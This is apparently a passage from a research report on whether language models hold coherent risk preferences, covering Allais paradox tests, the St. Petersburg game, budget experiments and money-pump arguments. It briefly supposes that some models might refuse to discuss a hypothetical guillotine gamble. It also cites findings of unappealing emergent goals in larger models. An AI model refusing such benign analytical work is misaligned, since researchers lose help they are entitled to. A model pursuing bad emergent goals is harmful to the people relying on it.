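Opus 5's choices also depended on who would receive the tokens. It valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. If its utility has the form xᵃ, these amounts imply that a is about 0.88 and 0.75 respectively. With those values, it would take the riskier option in both questions of the common-ratio problem when choosing for itself, and the safer option in both when choosing for a person. Both patterns obey the independence axiom, but changing the recipient between the two questions could produce choices that look like a violation.

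The final result could reflect a real violation of the independence axiom. As the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept for a sure payment grew from about 5% to 15%. A utility function can account for this caution if it depends on the size of the prizes. But if it depends on the gamble's expected value, it could break the axiom, because the matched pair in a common-ratio problem has the same prizes but much lower expected values. A model could then choose a sure $3,000 over a gamble but take the riskier option in the matched pair. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the prizes and the expected value together, so their results fit both explanations.

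## Coherent preferences or learned answers

A language model can give two answers that obey the independence axiom without having coherent preferences. At least four explanations fit such a pair:

- The model has a stable utility function. It values each outcome in the same way from one question to the next and weights those values by probability.
- It calculates the expected value of each option and picks the higher one.
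- It recognises a famous puzzle and gives the solution that textbooks approve, which is to choose the safer option twice or the riskier option twice.
- It follows a simple bias, such as always taking the option with the largest prize.

The published problems do little to distinguish these explanations, because a model will gamble every time whether it calculates expected values, picks the option with the largest prize or maximizes any of many utility functions.

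### Changing the test

The explanations make different predictions once the experimenter changes the questions.

| Change | Stable utility function | Expected-value calculation | Recalled solution | Largest-prize bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | choices may change, but still agree within each matched pair | choices change when the expected values cross | the familiar answer persists, or consistency fails | gambles at any odds |
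| Unfamiliar wording | no change | no change if the model can find the numbers | consistency fails | no change if the largest prize is easy to spot |
| Outcomes other than money | still consistent, perhaps with a different attitude to risk | no clear answer unless the outcomes come in amounts | consistency probably fails | works wherever one outcome is clearly best |
| No written reasoning | same leaning, more errors | more errors, especially with awkward numbers | little change | little change |
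| Separate conversations | no change | no change | consistency falls, unless the model learned a specific pair of answers | no change |

The payoffs are the easiest thing to change. If the experimenter raises both $3,000 prizes in the common-ratio problem to $3,400, the safer option has the higher expected value in both decisions. A model that maximises expected value should then choose the safer option twice, while one with the largest-prize bias still gambles. If the experimenter lowers the prizes to $2,800 instead, the riskier option has the higher expected value in both. A model with square-root utility would still choose the safer option, because it values an 80% chance of $4,000 at only $2,560.

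Giving a model the two problems in separate conversations keeps it from choosing its second answer to match its first. This matters because the textbook solution only requires the two answers to agree.

In *The Allais Paradox*, Mongin (2018) describes a largely forgotten example with outcomes other than money. The French engineer Morlat proposed it at the Paris meeting of 1952.

| | Cautious option | Bold option |
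|---|---|---|
| First decision | 1% chance of the guillotine, 49% chance of 1,000 francs, 50% chance of 2,000 francs | 2% chance of the guillotine, 48% chance of 1,000 francs, 50% chance of 1 million francs |
| Second decision | 49% chance of the guillotine, 1% chance of 1,000 francs, 50% chance of 2,000 francs | 50% chance of the guillotine, 50% chance of 1 million francs |

The second decision replaces a 48% chance of 1,000 francs with a 48% chance of death under both options, so this is a common-consequence problem. Morlat reported that many people he asked were cautious in the first decision and bold in the second. No option is certain, and death by guillotine has no obvious value to use in an expected-value calculation. A model is less likely to have seen a worked solution to this problem than one to Allais's. Some models might refuse to discuss executions, but an experimenter could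 substitute a milder disaster.

### Finding the sure amount

Stated valuations reveal more than choices do, and the paired valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues used with people would also work on a model. Let S be the sure sum that the model treats as equal to an 80% chance of $4,000, and let T be the prize for which it treats a 25% chance of T as equal to a 20% chance of $4,000. If the model maximises expected utility and u(0) = 0, then u(S) = 0.8u($4,000) and 0.25u(T) = 0.20u($4,000), so u(T) is also 0.8u($4,000) and S equals T.

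| Respondent | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Square-root utility | $2,560 | $2,560 |
| Largest-prize bias | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's median values | about $2,270 | about $3,535 |

The last row also shows why so many people switch in Kahneman and Tversky's problem. The safe prize of $3,000 lies between the two amounts, so the median chooser prefers it to the gamble when it is certain but chooses the gamble in the matched pair. The same preferences would produce no switch if the safe prize were $2,000 or $3,800.

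If an experimenter asks a model to name the amounts, the model may calculate them. A better method is to offer a range of sure sums, each in its own conversation, and find the sum at which the model gambles half the time. Logistic noise does not move this point, because the two options have equal expected utility there in both versions. A fixed bias towards the first option does not move it either if the experimenter averages over both orders. However, the share of risky choices changes only a quarter as fast around this point in the scaled-down version, so locating it equally precisely takes about 16 times as many answers.

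A result of $3,200 both times could mean that the model calculates expected values or that it values money linearly. Testing other outcomes helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the model also treats an 80% chance of 40 days' holiday as equal to a certain 32 days, and an 80% chance of curing 40 patients as equal to curing 32 for certain. It would be a strange coincidence for its utility to be linear in all three, so a habit of calculation would be the better explanation.

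### GPT-4's budgets

GPT-4 did not maximise expected value when it had to divide a budget. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) asked it to split 100 points between two assets in each of 25 rounds. Each asset had a 50% chance of being the only one to pay out, and the returns changed every round. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a human decision maker in one version and as a recommendation system for customers in another.

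GPT-4's choices were almost perfectly consistent. On a scale where 1 means that some stable ranking explains every choice, it averaged 0.998 as a decision maker and 1.000 as a recommender, both higher than the human subjects' scores. On a separate index, its choices were also much closer to expected utility than people's were.

An expected-value maximiser would put all 100 points into the asset with the higher return. To describe what GPT-4 did instead, Kim and colleagues fitted two numbers. One is risk aversion, ρ, where utility is proportional to x^(1−ρ) if ρ is below 1. The other, β, comes from Gul's 1991 model of disappointment aversion, which can accommodate the Allais paradox. In that model, a probability p of winning a prize, with nothing otherwise, counts as

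p / (1 + β(1 − p)).

A positive β gives extra weight to the disappointing outcome, and a negative β gives extra weight to the better one. As a decision maker, GPT-4 averaged 0.590 for ρ and −0.106 for β. The human average for β was about 0.28, so GPT-4 departed from expected utility in the opposite direction to people.

With those values, GPT-4 would put about 65 points into an asset that returned 90 cents a point and 35 into one that returned 50 cents. This is evidence against expected-value calculation as the explanation of all its choices, and it looks like evidence for a stable utility function. A simple rule of thumb could produce nearly the same result. If β is zero, an expected-utility maximiser divides the points between assets A and B in the ratio

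x_B / x_A = (r_B / r_A)^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where x is the number of points and r the return on each. When ρ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the best division is in proportion to the returns. That would put 64 points into the better asset in the same example. When ρ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, the best division is half and half. A model that used either rule without considering risk at all would therefore look like a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

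The fitted values also conflict with GPT-4's choices in the Allais problems. They imply sure amounts of about $2,450 for S and $2,350 for T. Both are below $3,000, so a chooser with these values would take the safer option in both common-ratio decisions. GPT-4 chose the riskier option in both when Nobandegani and colleagues tested it. The model was consistent within each task, but one utility function does not explain both. The experiments used different prompts and perhaps different versions of GPT-4, which may account for the conflict, so the model's preferences may have depended partly on the prompt.

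Other results from the experiment support this interpretation. Kim and colleagues showed GPT-4 up to 175 choices made by a simulated customer and asked for recommendations that this customer would like. With more examples, the recommendations followed the customer's risk aversion more closely but hardly reflected their disappointment aversion. When the examples came from a human subject who had picked dominated portfolios, GPT-4 recommended dominated portfolios too.

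In both original treatments, GPT-4 could have stayed consistent by copying the pattern of its earlier answers. As a decision maker, it saw those answers in each new prompt, and as a recommender, it gave all 25 answers in one reply. Every gamble was also 50-50, so no two of them form an Allais pair.

### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value, provides a sharper test of whether a cautious answer comes from a stable preference. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, and the number of tosses has no limit, but people typically offer only a small sum to play.

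Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most they would pay to play the game. Most models gave modest bids, with a median of $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at temperature 0.7. Such bids are compatible with expected utility. For example, an agent with square-root utility and no other wealth values the game at $5.83.

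The experimenters then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. The limit can only make the game worse, since the unlimited version pays at least as much for every sequence of tosses. The agent with square-root utility would lower its valuation by about a cent. But Huang and colleagues classed 25 of the models at temperature 0 and 26 at temperature 0.7 as bidding the expected value.

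The median bid at temperature 0.7 implies that at least 14 models offered $10 or less for the unlimited game. At least 12 of them must therefore have offered more for the worse game. No stable utility function that rises with money can explain this pattern, although a low bid for the unlimited game alone would have looked like a human preference. The models seem to have given a plausible small number when the expected value was infinite and the expected value itself when it was finite.

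Changes in wealth had a similar effect. When the prompt said the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models bid nearly all of it, and only five increased their bids moderately, as people tend to. Adding "Imagine you are a human" made some responses more human-like but left 65% of the patterns in the same category. In three pairs of Qwen models, instruction tuning usually lowered the bids and made fewer models follow the mathematical limits, but most of the tuned models' patterns still weren't human-like.

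The prompts asked for only a number, and reasoning was off for most models. The bids of $21 therefore suggest that a model can give an expected value without writing out its reasoning. It may calculate the value internally or remember it, because shortened versions of the game are a standard exercise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause. They also took their description of human behaviour from earlier research and did not give people the same prompts.

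Testing directly for memorisation requires knowing what a model was trained on. OLMo's training data are public, so an experimenter could search them for Allais's and Kahneman and Tversky's problems, then compare OLMo's answers to those problems with its answers to equivalent ones that do not appear in the data. An experimenter could also give a model the opening of a published problem and see whether it continues with the original amounts. This would show that the model had memorised the text, but the equivalent problems would still be needed to learn whether memorisation determines its choices.

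### Coherence in larger models and as a training target

Other researchers have tested whether larger models have coherent values in general. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, though some of the goals that emerge are unappealing. If this holds for outcomes without natural amounts, a habit of calculating expected value is a poor explanation, because there are no amounts to average. The finding remains contested. Andrews also reports that Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested such preferences.

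Budget experiments with food support the same conclusion as Mazeika and colleagues' result, but more weakly. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the consistency scale for each of four kinds of choice, including food. Calculating expected value can't explain the food result, because it is irrelevant to a choice between foods. But a model that always spends half its budget on each food would also score perfectly. In another experiment Andrews cites, assigning a model a persona, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent, which would be odd if a single utility function governed them.

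Developers could also train models to be consistent. Andrews proposes giving a model artificial choice problems and scoring how far its answers depart from some standard of rationality. That score would then serve as a penalty in training. For bets, the penalty could be the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities. For choices within a budget, it could be how much the budgets must shrink before a utility function fits the choices. Neither penalty requires human feedback or correct answers. Andrews doesn't train a model this way, and the training gains he cites mostly concern consistent probabilities.

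If developers adopted the proposal, they could infer little from a good score on the training problems about how the model had achieved it. Maximising expected value, maximising square-root utility and dividing every budget in half would each remove the budget penalty. Training might favour whichever rule is easiest to learn. Andrews suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising a model whose choices differ, which would discourage rules that depend on one wording.

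A trained preference could still be real. People's preferences also have causes, and a model that chose consistently across new payoffs, outcomes and descriptions would behave as if it had a utility function, whatever the source of its preferences. Andrews stresses that this would not make the utility function a good one, since a model can coherently pursue a terrible goal.

### Allais's defence and Savage's revision

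So far, this report has treated violations of the independence axiom as failures of coherence, but Allais thought that a rational person could violate it. Mongin argues from the records of the 1952 meeting that Allais meant the paradox to show this. Most of Allais's opponents had already conceded that expected utility theory described real behaviour badly, but they defended it as a standard for rational behaviour.

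Allais required a rational person only to rank options consistently, respect stochastic dominance, and use objective probabilities where they exist. He gave two reasons such a person might violate independence. A very prudent person may value a guaranteed fortune for its certainty, but follow expected value when nothing is certain. The value of one chance in a lottery may also depend on the lottery's other chances. For example, an 11% chance of $1 million means something different when the other 89% also pays $1 million than when it pays nothing.

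The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* defends the complementarity argument by comparing the shared prize to a safety net, which allows someone to take more risk elsewhere. In a mixture, however, the shared prize arrives only when the gamble isn't played, so it can't cushion a loss on that gamble. Someone might still care about the overall chance of ending up with nothing, but that concern requires a separate argument.

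Mongin has the more general reservation that Allais's reasons may make his choices reasonable but do not make the alternative irrational. Consistency allows a person to give great weight to certainty but does not require it, just as it allows but does not require a steeply curved utility function.

Savage defended independence by revising his answer after laying out the gambles on a hundred tickets. Mongin compares Savage's method to the way moral philosophers adjust judgements and principles until they agree. The method gives authority to independence only for someone who, on reflection, finds the principle more convincing than the original choices.

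Savage's best-known illustration of the sure-thing principle makes it look better supported than it is. A businessman decides that he would buy a property whether the Republican or the Democrat won an election, so he should buy it now. Pawitan and Lee point out that this example compares only two acts and really illustrates dominance, which Allais accepted.

In 1972 Hagen raised a different objection, which is that Savage's arrangement of the tickets is not the only one. The matched pair could look like this instead:

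| | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

The probabilities are the same as before, but crossing out the tickets on which both options pay the same no longer makes this decision identical to the one with the sure million. Savage's argument therefore also needs the premise that only the probabilities matter, not which tickets win. Allais can hardly object to that premise, since he described the gambles only in terms of probabilities. Under Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, however, which tickets win can also matter.

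Several experiments in the 1960s and 1970s tested whether ordinary people would revise their choices as Savage did. MacCrimmon (1968) gave businesspeople arguments for each side and then interviewed them. Their choices moved towards independence, but the interviewer may have influenced them. Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. After reading an argument against their original answers, 17 of the 29 subjects made Allais's choices. In a second experiment, subjects rated the arguments before choosing and often did not follow the one they preferred.

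Mongin recommends a procedure in which people choose between gambles, rate some general rules and then choose between new gambles. He counts them as rational if their final choices follow the rules they endorsed. The same procedure would suit language models. A model that endorsed independence but broke it on new gambles in separate conversations would probably have learned only to state the rule. One that endorsed a preference for certainty and applied it throughout would violate the axiom, but would more plausibly have a coherent preference.

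### Money pumps and resolute choice

The main practical argument for independence is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent makes the usual common-ratio violation. It prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but it also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The agent holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if a game goes ahead, and the game has a 25% chance of going ahead. It pays $1 to exchange this ticket for one that gives it an 80% chance of $4,000 if the game goes ahead, which is a 20% chance overall. If the game does go ahead, the agent prefers the sure $3,000 and pays another $1 to change back, so it has its original ticket and $2 less. If the game is off, it has lost $1.

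The second fee could be much larger. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values would value an 80% chance of $4,000 at about $2,270, so they would pay up to about $730 to exchange it for the sure $3,000.

The argument assumes that agents carry out the plans they make and that at each stage they consider only what can still happen. Hammond (1988) showed that these two premises together imply independence. The agent in the example considers only what can still happen, but it does not carry out its plan. An agent that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first one.

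In response to *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that foresight isn't enough to protect the agent. Suppose the agent holds the ticket for the gamble and will have a free chance to exchange it later. It prefers to keep the gamble for now, but it knows that it would take the sure $3,000 if the game went ahead. It may therefore pay to remove the later offer, even though it could keep the gamble for free by refusing that offer.

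An agent can avoid both losses by sticking to its plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice in 1990. It chooses the gamble at the start and refuses the sure $3,000 later. This keeps Hammond's first premise and gives up the second, so the agent can violate independence without losing money to these trades. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a related comment by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who argues that the case for utility theory assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities once they learn that they did not happen.

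The best objection to resolute choice is that once the game goes ahead, the agent prefers the sure $3,000 and can take it, but turns it down because of a plan that made sense when the game might still have been called off. A defender can reply that people often keep commitments after doing so has become a burden. But most commitments have a continuing reason behind them, such as a promise to someone else or a reputation to protect, and this agent has only its earlier ranking of plans.

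Standard Allais tests can't show whether a model is resolute, because each question is about a single decision. To test this, an experimenter could ask the model for a plan, announce in the same conversation that the game is going ahead, and then offer the sure $3,000 for a small fee. Across separate conversations, a model can follow an earlier plan only if the new prompt includes it or training has made the plan a habit. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showing that language models with intransitive preferences can be exploited through trades. Showing the same for models that violate independence would require the sequential test.

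### Weighing risk and redefining outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a form of rank-dependent utility, as a theory of rational choice. Quiggin's theory and prospect theory, by contrast, mainly describe how people choose, so Thornley objects when *On The Independence Axiom* counts them as evidence that independence is too strong a requirement.

The central premise of Buchak's theory is that how much someone values outcomes is separate from their attitude to risk. Suppose someone values every dollar equally but squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth $25 to them. Expected utility theory can represent the same caution only by assuming that they value the first $25 as much as the next $75. Buchak's theory lets them value money linearly and give the worse outcome three quarters of the weight. The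 best objection is that they may be vulnerable to a money pump. If their weighting curve produces the common-ratio switch, they face the same trades as before and need resolute choice, or something like it, to avoid a loss.

Another proposal keeps the axiom and counts disappointment, like regret, as part of the outcome, so the usual answers need not violate independence. Gul's theory instead leaves the outcomes as sums of money and adjusts their weights. Treating disappointment as part of the outcome is plausible for people, since it is unpleasant and a sensible person would want to avoid it.

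If outcomes can be redescribed in any way, no choice can violate the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* therefore targets a version in which outcomes are only things like money or lives saved. This version does rule out some choices, including the usual Allais choices. A defender of the axiom could try to count a feeling as part of an outcome only when there is independent evidence for it, such as what people report after losing or what they pay to avoid the feeling.

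For a language model, that evidence depends on who receives the money. A model choosing for a user can reasonably consider the user's disappointment, but it is much less clear that a model choosing for itself has any disappointment to avoid. An experimenter could tell the model that the recipient will never learn what the options were. The recipient then can't regret the choice, so a model that switched only to spare them regret should stop switching.
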